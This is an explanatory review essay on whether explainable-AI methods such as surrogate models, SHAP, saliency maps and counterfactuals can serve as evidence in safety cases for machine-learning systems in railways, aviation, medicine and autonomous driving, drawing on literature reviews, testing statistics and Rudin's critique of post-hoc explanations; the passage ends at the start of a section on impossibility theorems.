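# Explainable AI and the safety assurance of safety-critical systems

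## What explainable AI and safety assurance are, and why they were brought together

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for explaining, in terms people can understand, how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on example data instead of from rules a programmer wrote, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Safety assurance comes from a different field, the engineering of safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Railway signalling, flight controls and medical ventilators are examples. *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) defines safety assurance as the activities, over a system's whole life, that build a confident argument that the system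 has met its safety requirements or targets.

Explainable AI (XAI) and safety assurance came together when machine learning began to move into safety-critical systems. Engineers had long based their confidence in a system on written specifications and readable program logic, and a trained model usually has neither. XAI seemed to offer a way to make some of the model's logic readable.

### From hazard to safety case

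Safety work on a conventional system starts with identifying its hazards, the states that can lead to harm, such as a train moving with its doors open. Engineers estimate the risk, usually by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Where the risk is too high, they write requirements that make the hazard less likely or make its consequences less severe. For example, they might require the train's doors to stay locked above 3 km/h.

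Many requirements also include a safety target, which is a maximum rate of dangerous failure. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these targets into four Safety Integrity Levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The car industry and aviation have their own levels. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) puts the target at the strictest levels at about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation.

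Verification then checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, such as the doors staying locked above 3 km/h. Validation checks whether those requirements fit the intended use. The door system may pass every verification test and still be dangerous if passengers can fall from a train moving at 2 km/h.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineers' body, currently defines the notation. A minimal example for the train doors has three boxes.

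```
+---------------------------+          +---------------------------+
| GOAL G1                   |          | CONTEXT C1                |
| The doors stay locked     |--------▷ | Line 2 passenger service, |
| above 3 km/h              |          | door software version 4.1 |
+---------------------------+          +---------------------------+
              |
              ▼
+---------------------------+
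| SOLUTION Sn1              |
| Door-lock test report     |
+---------------------------+
```

The goal is a claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false. The context limits where the claim applies. The solution, which a proper drawing shows as a circle, only refers to a piece of evidence. The author uses the solid arrow to assert that the test report is enough to establish the goal. A reviewer may disagree, perhaps because nobody tested the doors with an iced-up speed sensor. SCSC point out that documenting an argument in this notation does not make it true. Real safety cases contain many such boxes, with goals supported by smaller goals and "strategy" boxes that describe the reasoning between them. Engineers also reuse assurance patterns, which are templates for part of a case with blanks for the claims and evidence.

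An explanation of a machine-learning model would normally appear at the bottom of this diagram, as a solution. Somebody then has to write the goal above it and justify the claim that the explanation supports that goal.

### What machine learning breaks

The first problem is an incomplete specification. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to test against. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists the details it leaves out, including which characteristics make something a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the person may be, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate before it does something unsafe. For all but trivial applications, nobody can write down the correct output for every possible input, so training data take the place of a full specification and define the required behaviour only by example.

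Burton therefore states safety as a contract. Let *A* be the assumptions about the operating conditions, *G* the guarantees that the output must satisfy, and *M* the machine-learning system. Then for every input *i*:

$$A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

The guarantees must hold whenever the assumptions do. Engineers cannot prove this for every image a car might encounter, so they require only that the guarantees hold with at least some minimum probability over the inputs the system will receive. To calculate that probability, they would need to know how often each kind of input occurs on real roads, which they never know exactly for a system as complex as an autonomous car. A failure rate measured on a test set is an approximation, and its error depends on how well the test set matches real-world conditions.

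Medicine has a similar problem. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Jia, McDermid and colleagues observe that developers often replace the missing specification with human performance, which they try to exceed. Human performance is an inconsistent benchmark for validation because clinicians differ from one another and from day to day, and they may disagree about the best treatment for the same patient.

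Reviewers also cannot inspect a neural network as they would conventional safety software, where they can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code. A neural network has millions of numerical weights. Even a reviewer who could follow them might not recognise what they stood for, because the model's features need not match the ones people use, as McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. Some image classifiers, for example, change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for a person to see.

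There is also a numerical gap, which Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues show by contrasting the strictest safety targets with the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent in ordinary AI work. The targets are per hour and the accuracy is per output, but a rough conversion shows the size of the gap. A model that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour and, at 99% accuracy, gets 360 of them wrong. Most of those errors will do no harm, since the next image may correct them or another component may catch them. Still, a safety argument has to explain how a system whose model makes hundreds of errors an hour can have only one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

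### How far testing can go

The obvious remedy is to run the system for long enough and count its failures. The arithmetic is short. Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *t* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ hours}) = e^{-pt}$$

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the test must be so long that a system with rate *p* would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

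$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If *p* is one in a billion, *t* is about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a dangerous failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints the same figures from an annex to IEC 61508. The figures for functions that work continuously are as follows, with the hours converted to years for one unit on test.

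| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 340,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 34,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 340 |

Running a thousand units side by side would cut the time needed for SIL 1 to about four months, but SIL 4 would still take more than three centuries. The requirement is easier to meet for functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. For these, the annex requires 300,000 successful demands at SIL 4.

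Conventional software has the same problems, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. They found that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running 10,000 copies should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Finding and fixing bugs along the way hardly helps. They extrapolated the rate at which six real programs had improved as bugs were fixed, and calculated that the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

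Cars face a looser benchmark because people crash fairly often. In 2013, the American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. At 25 miles an hour, the human rate is about one death in 3.7 million hours, which makes the benchmark about 270 times less strict than one in a billion hours.

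Fleets have since driven about this far. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars have driven 271 million driverless miles, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to draw some conclusions about them. For deaths, RAND's 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes none occur, and estimating a fatality rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Daniels and Tudor add that a failure rate applies only to the software version tested, on the same hardware and in the same kind of use, so it may no longer hold after a significant update.

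Their deeper objection is to the assumption of a constant failure rate. If a program's 16-bit counter causes a wrong output when it wraps round to zero, the program runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failure before failing on 29 February 2020. On this view, the formula gives false confidence even to people who can test for the required number of hours. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical testing of software, while the aviation standard DO-178C rejects failure rates for software.

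Others think the formula is too pessimistic, since it assumes that nobody knows anything about the system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, one contributor argued that road miles should add to the confidence developers had before the first drive, because nobody would build such a vehicle without extensive precautions. That seems a fairer model of how engineers reason, but it also requires some basis for the earlier confidence.

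In conventional software, much of the evidence for safety comes from reading the code. A competent reviewer may find a faulty 16-bit counter in an afternoon, even though no feasible amount of testing would be certain to reveal it. A neural network can contain an equivalent fault without any line of code that a reviewer could identify as the cause. Burton concludes that measured failure rates will typically not be enough, and that a safety case also needs evidence about weaknesses within the model. Examining the inside of the model is one of five approaches to safety assurance that Silva Neto and colleagues found in the research; the others are black-box testing, safety envelopes that restrict what the AI can do, fail-safe design, and a controlled process over the system's life.

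### The kinds of explanation

The main families are easiest to tell apart with a single example. Suppose a model advises ground crews on whether a helicopter gearbox is fit to fly. It uses vibration, oil temperature and the amount of metal in the oil to estimate the probability that the gearbox is failing.

The simplest option is to build an interpretable model, one that a person can follow. Here it might be a short decision tree that grounds the aircraft if vibration is above one limit and metal is above another. The model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches what the model does. This becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows, because a tree with hundreds of branches is hard to follow.

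All the other families consist of post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model that people cannot follow. One kind uses a surrogate model, an interpretable model fitted to imitate the opaque one. The popular method LIME fits a surrogate for one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the gearbox's readings, records the opaque model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The crew might learn that, for readings close to today's, each extra unit of vibration adds four percentage points to the predicted probability of failure. Other methods fit a surrogate to the whole model. In either case, the explanation's value depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model does.

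Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output: vibration a great deal, oil temperature rather less. On images the scores become a saliency map, a picture in which the influential regions light up. The best-known scoring method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint gain among the players. The inputs are the players and the prediction is the gain. For an input *i* from the full set *N*,

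$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* ranges over every group of inputs that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights each group by the probability that exactly those inputs come before *i* when the inputs are added in random order. The Shapley value of an input is therefore the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of the inputs.

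In an example with just two inputs, vibration and temperature, the model's output is 0.10 when neither is known, 0.50 with vibration alone, 0.20 with temperature alone, and 0.90 with both. Vibration adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.55. Temperature adds 0.10 or 0.40, which averages to 0.25. The two values add up to exactly the rise from 0.10 to 0.90, which is part of the method's appeal. The number of groups of inputs doubles with every extra input, so software usually approximates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model to calculate them. Someone also has to decide what "unknown" means for a model that expects a full set of readings. Critics have since proved that the resulting scores can mislead about which inputs matter.

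A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have passed the gearbox if vibration had been 10% lower. A good counterfactual alters few readings, stays close to the original input and describes something that could really happen. Jia and colleagues also see counterfactuals as a way to measure robustness. If even the nearest counterfactual is far from the actual input, small disturbances are unlikely to flip the prediction, so the distance can serve as a robustness score. A search method that misses the nearest counterfactual will overstate the model's robustness.

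Other methods instead look for the influential training examples that did most to shape a prediction. A puzzling "fit to fly" prediction might result from three old records that a technician labelled wrongly. The direct way to find influential examples is to delete one record, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes, then repeat for the next record. This is impractical on large data sets, so researchers use mathematical approximations called influence functions.

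Concept-based explanations use ideas people already have. If the model judged photographs of gear teeth, a saliency map might highlight a patch of metal without showing what about it mattered. An engineer could instead collect pictures of pitting, a recognised form of wear, and measure how strongly that concept affects the prediction.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

An explanation that suits one of these people may be useless to another. McDermid and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. They also distinguish explanations by timing, since either kind may come before, with or after a prediction. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) used the difference between verification and validation to separate what various communities mean when they ask an AI system "why?".

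Developers want to find and repair faults. Influential training examples can lead them to bad labels or to groups that the training data hardly cover, as when a hospital's patients differ from the population the model was trained on. Developers can also check an explanation easily by fixing the suspected cause and retraining.

Assessors and regulators decide whether the system may go into service. They need mostly global explanations, before deployment, as evidence for a stated claim. Jia and colleagues, who built a safety case for a model that advises on taking hospital patients off ventilators, say XAI contributes mainly to validation. Clinicians can use a ranking of inputs to judge whether the model relies on medically sensible factors. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to extracted rules for this purpose because clinicians agree more readily about which factors matter than about a rule.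 They see no role for XAI in showing that the software itself is correctly built, since established methods already do this.

Operators, such as clinicians and remote pilots, must decide whether to act on a prediction, so they need a local explanation immediately, in terms they can understand under pressure. They are also the people a poor explanation can harm most directly, because an explanation that looks more rigorous than it is encourages unwarranted trust in the system.

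Accident investigators come last and have more time. They need a local, retrospective explanation from the version of the model that was running on the day of the accident, since retraining may have changed the logic. A high score for vibration describes how the model worked but, as McDermid and colleagues stress, doesn't explain why vibration *should* have counted for so much. That depends on how people chose the training data and decided how many false alarms to accept for each missed fault, so investigators also need the records of those decisions.

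## What literature reviews say about the state of the field

Silva Neto and colleagues call explainable AI an emerging area and list this as one of the difficulties of using it in safety assurance. Their only source for this description is *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021), which traces the subject back to the 1970s. The field could still be immature, but for reasons other than its age.

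Reviews are good evidence of what researchers study, how they study it and what they report, but weak evidence that a method works, because a review can't make up for poor testing in the studies it covers.

### Explanation since the 1970s

Early AI programs called expert systems stored a specialist's knowledge as written rules. The most famous one that could show its reasoning was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. One of its rules concluded, with a strength of 0.6, that an organism was *Bacteroides* if it was gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. A doctor could type "how" to trace a conclusion down the chain of rules to its basis, which in this example was those three facts. Typing "why" traced the chain upward to the larger goal that the current step served.

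MYCIN's explanation was a trace of the rules it had used, so there was little doubt that it matched the system's reasoning. However, the trace was mainly useful to the engineers who maintained the rules. Rex, published in 1992, was designed to help other readers by turning an expert system's reasoning into a story that ran from the data to the conclusion. But Rex was a separate program with its own knowledge base, and it worked out its own route to the conclusion. Its explanation could therefore differ from the expert system's reasoning, a problem that predates efforts to explain deep neural networks.

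Confalonieri and colleagues write that, with machine learning, explanation came to mean fitting a surrogate model, a simpler model that approximates the original. LIME, one such method, works less well when a model has many inputs or a complicated boundary between its outputs, because its simple formula then needs more terms to stay accurate and becomes harder to read. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one input, can mislead when inputs are correlated. In a model of bicycle hire, such a plot understated how much high temperatures reduced demand, because temperature and humidity tend to be correlated. A plot for the gearbox model would have the same problem if vibration and metal in the oil usually rose together.

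Research on recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, has a different aim. Explanations in these systems include "customers who bought this also bought that", and many studies test which form users prefer. Businesses may want persuasive explanations because they make a purchase more likely, but persuading someone to accept a wrong output is dangerous in a hospital or a cockpit. Researchers in this area also value "scrutability", the ability of users to tell the system it is wrong, which would be far more useful to a clinician than persuasion.

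The fourth line of work, neural-symbolic learning, combines neural networks with logical rules. Some of its methods extract rules from a network's weights, and others use only its inputs and outputs. Trepan, a 1995 method of the second kind, builds a decision tree using the network's predictions in place of the correct answers. A branch can test whether at least two of three conditions hold. A person can inspect the finished tree, but it also imitates the network's mistakes.

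### No agreed definition and no guarantee of fidelity

Confalonieri and colleagues found no clear agreement on what an explanation is or what makes one good. This is a problem for safety assessors, who need a criterion for rejecting bad explanations.

More seriously, they write that most methods cannot guarantee an explanation's fidelity to the underlying model, even approximately, and that most metrics cannot reliably express the uncertainty. If a surrogate agrees with the gearbox model on 98% of readings, its fidelity score is the same whether the other 2% are scattered harmlessly or include most of the readings from failing gearboxes.

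The review treats counterfactual explanations as always truthful because they come directly from the model's outputs. This is correct in a narrow sense. Running the model with 10% lower vibration can show that it would then pass the gearbox, but not that vibration was the only factor that mattered or that the model would behave similarly for the next aircraft.

The review ends with seven properties that explanations should have. Confalonieri and colleagues chose them with users in mind, so the last column below is an interpretation of what each would mean for safety.

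| Property | What the explanation should do | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Show how inputs and outputs are causally related | Direct: helps engineers find and remove the source of a fault |
| Counterfactual | Answer "why this instead of that?" | Some: can show how close a decision was to going the other way |
| Social | Fit into a dialogue suited to the person's knowledge | Indirect: may help an operator understand |
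| Selective | Give the causes relevant to that person and leave out others | Mixed: saves time, but may omit the cause of a hazard |
| Transparent | Show the system's logic and help people notice errors | Direct |
| Semantic | Connect to formally defined concepts | Indirect: could connect the explanation to a written requirement |
| Interactive | Let people revise knowledge, which may go back into the model | Mixed: may improve the model, but also changes the version that was assessed |

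Four of the seven are mainly about communication. Fidelity is not on the list, although the review raises it as a concern. A safety engineer would probably put it first, because a clear, well-chosen explanation that misdescribes what the model does is worse than no explanation.

The evidence on selectivity is also mixed. The review cites social science research that found people usually want an explanation to give one or two causes. But it also cites a 2013 experiment in which completeness mattered more than soundness for helping people understand a system accurately, and oversimplified explanations reduced their trust.

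### What the safety literature contains

Confalonieri and colleagues did not aim to cover the literature completely, and they do not discuss safety assurance. Silva Neto and colleagues searched the literature on that subject systematically. On 26 August 2022, they searched five databases for papers that combined a term from AI with one from safety assurance, such as "hazard analysis" or "safety case". They excluded preprints because of concerns about quality.

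Silva Neto and colleagues found 5,090 papers after removing duplicates. From the titles, abstracts and keywords, they discarded 4,112 as irrelevant and identified 329 that might deal with the safety assurance of AI-based systems. They read these 329 in full and scored each from 0 to 6 for quality and relevance, which put 144 in the top group. Silva Neto led every stage and discussed the results with the others, so the scores probably depend a good deal on one person's judgement.

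The search terms also affect what can be concluded about XAI from the review. The search would have missed a paper that tested an explanation method thoroughly but never mentioned a safety activity. It may also have missed some papers because it excluded words such as "drug" to avoid pharmaceutical research, which could remove a paper on an AI system that recommends doses.

The five approaches that the review identified have rather different kinds of evidence behind them.

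| Approach | Example from the review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | Tests of a driverless vehicle on a 100-metre obstacle course found nearly 1% of scenarios unsafe | Nobody can test every situation |
| Safety envelopes | In simulation, fixed limits prevented a car with a neural controller from hitting the vehicle in front | The limits are hard to define and may waste the AI's abilities |
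| Fail-safe design | For neural networks in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, analysis proved 98.8% of the tested settings safe and could not decide the rest | The calculations become very expensive |
| Explainable AI with white-box analysis | A neural controller for a gas turbine, with its expected behaviour written as rules, met three safety requirements | Large networks remain very hard to analyse |
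| A process covering the whole life of the system | A 12-step process for neural networks in driverless vehicles | Many proposals lack technical detail or a case study |

Kurd, Kelly and colleagues began the gas turbine work in 2004. Human experts wrote fuzzy rules, which allow conditions to be partly true, and these guided the network's learning. The three requirements were to avoid engine surge, overheated turbine blades and excessive speed. The approach is unusually close to what a safety case needs because the readable rules relate to named hazards.

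In two other studies in the same group, much of the reported success was obtaining an explanation, and neither study established that the explanation would reduce dangerous errors. Nahata and colleagues built models to predict driving risk from 1,118 hours of data from 20 autonomous vehicles. Their decision trees and random forests, which combine many trees, could show how each input contributed to the prediction. The forests predicted better, but a single tree is easier to follow. Groza and colleagues extracted rules from models that diagnose two eye diseases but, as Silva Neto and colleagues note, did not examine safety concerns beyond explainability.

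The group also includes methods that most people would not call explanations. TensorFI introduces faults into a network to see whether it tolerates them, and DeepGauge measures how much of a network's internal behaviour a set of tests has covered. Both may well be useful to an assessor, but they are white-box tests, so their results should not count as evidence that explanations work.

A more general reason for caution is that a "positive" result in this literature can mean only that the method ran and found something. Silva Neto and colleagues found that researchers who tried their method on a case study typically reported positive results. They name more than forty papers with positive results and six whose authors thought they had not fully met their aims. None of the six comes from the explainable AI group. The positive list includes the obstacle-course tests, even though the review considers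 a 1% rate of unsafe scenarios far too high for certification.

### The four burdens, and one weak citation

Silva Neto and colleagues conclude that explainable AI with white-box analysis has four drawbacks. It needs experts in both safety and AI, who are scarce. Explainable AI is still emerging. Explaining a system does not ensure that it is safe, a point they take from Jia and colleagues' work on ventilators. White-box analysis of large neural networks is so difficult that it may be infeasible for many applications.

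They also argue, about the last burden, that if engineers could properly understand the inside of a large network, they could have designed a simpler and more explainable model instead. This argument is partly convincing, particularly for data sets with a few meaningful inputs, but it assumes that people could have found the simple model without the complicated one. Trepan is a partial counterexample because it uses the network to train a decision tree. Learning from the network makes the tree less likely to fit odd cases in the training data and lets it grow deeper. Engineers could then deploy the tree and discard the network, provided the tree was accurate enough.

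The claim that XAI is burdened by being an emerging field has the weakest support. Confalonieri and colleagues describe explainability as "revived", after interest faded along with expert systems in the mid-1980s. Silva Neto and colleagues also acknowledge these earlier roots, and write that XAI became a research theme of its own only in the mid-2010s. Their citation of Confalonieri and colleagues therefore supports the claim that the current wave is recent. It also supports a stronger claim they could have made, that researchers had not agreed on definitions and most methods had no guarantee of fidelity.

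Confalonieri and colleagues did not study how well explanations serve safety assurance, so their review cannot support any conclusion about it. The review was also two years old when Silva Neto and colleagues cited it. Silva Neto and colleagues' own reading of 329 papers is much better evidence than that citation of how mature XAI is as safety evidence.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe a "vast and fragmented literature" on AI in safety-critical systems. Fragmentation seems to explain the field's problems better than newness does. An engineer can find a paper on nearly any combination of method and application, but may struggle to find two that test the same claim in the same way.

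### Explanations for autonomous driving

There is enough of this work on driving to have its own reviews. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, searched three databases in September 2023 and selected 84 papers. They criticise earlier reviews for using methods that others could not repeat. One of those reviews, by Atakishiyev and colleagues, proposed a framework for end-to-end driving, in which a single neural network replaces most of the usual chain of components. An explanation would accompany each driving action, and developers would use simulation and road tests to confirm that the car complied with regulations. Kuznietsov and colleagues object that the framework does not specify how particular explanation methods would fit into it.

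Their own review sorts the papers into five uses of XAI: interpretable models; surrogate models; interpretable monitors, which check a driving system's outputs; "auxiliary explanations", which the system produces about its own working, mostly as saliency maps; and interpretable methods for generating difficult traffic situations for testing. The review's tables also record which papers included a user study, and a count of the entries gives the following.

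| Use of XAI | Papers in the tables | With a user study |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable by design | 22 | 3 |
| Surrogate models | 10 | 4 |
| Interpretable monitors | 13 | 0 |
| Auxiliary explanations | 35 | 0 |

That makes seven out of 80. The five papers on generating test situations have no table. The count may be slightly low, because the text mentions a human evaluation in one of the papers on auxiliary explanations. People in that evaluation found explanations based on whole objects more persuasive than those based on pixels. As with recommender systems, persuasiveness is a poor measure of safety, because a driver could find an explanation convincing when the car was about to make a mistake.

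A missing user study matters less when no person has to understand the explanation. One monitor for traffic signs, for example, stores a typical saliency map for each type of sign. While the car is driving, the monitor covers parts of the camera image to find which regions affect the network's answer, then measures how far the resulting map is from the stored one. If the network reports a stop sign but relied on the background, the distance should be large. Engineers can count how many wrong answers the monitor catches and how many correct ones it rejects, and could compare these numbers with a safety target.

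Of the five uses, monitoring seems the most promising for assurance. However, a monitor that is too simple or biased may miss unsafe actions, and it also takes computing time from a system that has to react quickly. Kuznietsov and colleagues write that monitors greatly improve "(perceived) safety", which blurs the difference between perceived and actual safety, and an assessor would need evidence of actual safety.

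The case for auxiliary explanations is weaker. They are the largest group, and many are pictures for people to look at, yet the tables record no user studies. Many rely on attention weights, numbers inside a network that determine how strongly it draws on each part of its input. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that an explanation based on these weights may seem plausible without accurately showing how the network reached its decision. They consider post-hoc explanations based on Shapley values, attention maps or saliency maps inconsistent and possibly incorrect, and say that researchers usually evaluate auxiliary methods only superficially.

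The selection rules probably make the field look better than it is. They only admitted papers that proposed a concrete system, algorithm, framework or other new artefact, so a study that only tested somebody else's explanation method and found that it failed would not have qualified.

Kuznietsov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that XAI is essential for safe and trustworthy driving. They argue this mainly by comparing European and American guidelines for trustworthy AI with what explanations might provide, such as transparency and accountability. This is a reasonable argument for wanting good explanations, but it gives no reason to think that existing ones are good enough.

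Their proposed remedy, SafeX, would attach monitors and explanations to each part of the driving system, so that one layer might catch what another missed. The design is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a vehicle. Layers help most when they fail independently, but two explanations of the same network may miss the same faults. Silva Neto and colleagues raise a similar concern about using several AI components as backups for one another and recommend research into failures that would affect all of them at once.

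### Whether "immature" still holds in 2026

These reviews are all too old to describe the field as it is in 2026. Confalonieri and colleagues finished theirs in 2020, and the searches for the other two systematic reviews ended in August 2022 and September 2023. The reviews also contain little about the models that have since become most prominent. Kuznietsov and colleagues found few generative models, which produce text or images, and expected large language models to make opacity in driving systems a harder problem.

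"Emerging" was already a doubtful description of the field in 2022 and is harder to defend now, but "immature" still seems a fair starting assumption about post-hoc explanations used as safety evidence. The reviews' main complaints were that nobody could guarantee the fidelity of explanations and that few researchers tested them properly. More publications would not resolve either problem. Controlled tests against known faults might, and so might experiments that measure whether explanations help people catch more errors.

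The word "explainable" fits some methods much better than others. Engineers can check every branch of a short decision tree against a requirement, but they can't check a large network this way with a saliency map. Judging all "explainable AI" together is therefore too lenient on saliency maps or too harsh on decision trees.

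## Arguments and proofs about what an explanation can establish

The reviews found that most explanation methods have no guarantee of fidelity. Some researchers conclude that high-stakes systems should use interpretable models instead, while others conclude that good test results matter more than any explanation. Mathematical proofs can settle part of this dispute by answering some questions about what explanations can establish.

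### Whether assurance needs explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, takes the strictest position, arguing that people should use interpretable models for decisions that can do serious harm because post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If a surrogate model matched an opaque model in every respect, it would be an interpretable model that could replace the opaque one. A surrogate for a model that people really cannot follow must therefore differ from it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and users cannot know which those are.

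Even a surrogate that imitates a model's outputs well may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that never receives it. In the gearbox example, a surrogate might use age to decide which aircraft to ground, because old gearboxes vibrate more. Engineers would then look for a dependence on age that the model did not have.

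Rudin argues that saliency maps leave out too much. For one photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of evidence for "husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which part of the picture influenced the network, but not what the network did with it.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is persuasive for surrogates meant to stand in for a whole model, but it doesn't apply to explanations with a narrower scope. For example, the statement "The model would still ground this aircraft if the oil were five degrees cooler" can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model. An assessor still has to check that such an explanation covers what the safety claim depends on.

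The opposite position is that validated performance matters more than explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued for it in 2019, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued that current methods for explaining medical AI were unreliable for decisions about individual patients, and recommended rigorous validation instead.

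This position is strongest where failures are frequent enough to measure. A hospital, for example, can compare a model's advice with what happened to thousands of patients. For the strictest safety targets, no feasible amount of testing is enough, so developers also need other kinds of evidence.

Good test results can also come from a shortcut in the data. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that picked up the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the word could help predict disease in one hospital and mislead in another. A test at a second hospital might reveal a fall in accuracy, but somebody would still have to find the cause. Rudin, a severe critic of post-hoc explanations, writes that even one of these would have exposed the problem.

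Jia and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot assure safety by themselves, since safety depends on many aspects of a system, including its performance. This fits how a safety case works. An explanation may support the goal "the model relies on medically sensible factors", but the goal "the model misses fewer than one case in a thousand" requires measurements. On this view, the dispute is mostly about which goals a particular system needs and what evidence each goal requires.

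A more radical objection is that XAI methods do not produce explanations at all. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) attributes this view to Durán, who holds that scientific explanations have a precise structure that current XAI lacks. An assessor can probably set aside whether a method's output counts as an explanation and ask whether it supports the claim it is cited for in the safety case.

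### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When each input is a meaningful quantity, such as a person's age or a gearbox's vibration, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models performed just as well.

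Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which helped them correct errors in the data and rerun the models.

There is a theoretical reason to expect such results. For a finite data set, many different models often come close to the best possible accuracy, and together they are called the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to understand. However, we cannot tell from this argument whether such a model exists for a particular task, and finding one can be computationally very hard.

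Rudin's claim is less secure outside her own examples. The driving-risk study by Nahata and colleagues also used meaningful inputs, yet its random forests predicted better than a single tree. For images, Rudin relies on networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow partly by its head's resemblance to a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A person can follow the final sum of similarities, but the model as a whole does not seem fully interpretable, because a neural network still calculates each similarity in a way that is opaque.

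Even a small loss of accuracy may matter in a safety-critical system that makes thousands of predictions an hour. Two models with the same average accuracy may also perform differently on the rare cases that cause accidents, and the comparisons above do not measure this.

Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stronger would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The weaker would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones were. The weaker rule would suit safety assurance well if developers reported accuracy for each hazard separately, because assessors could then see how much accuracy the opaque model added for each one.

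### Why attribution scores can mislead about small changes

People often use feature attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. Researchers designing cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

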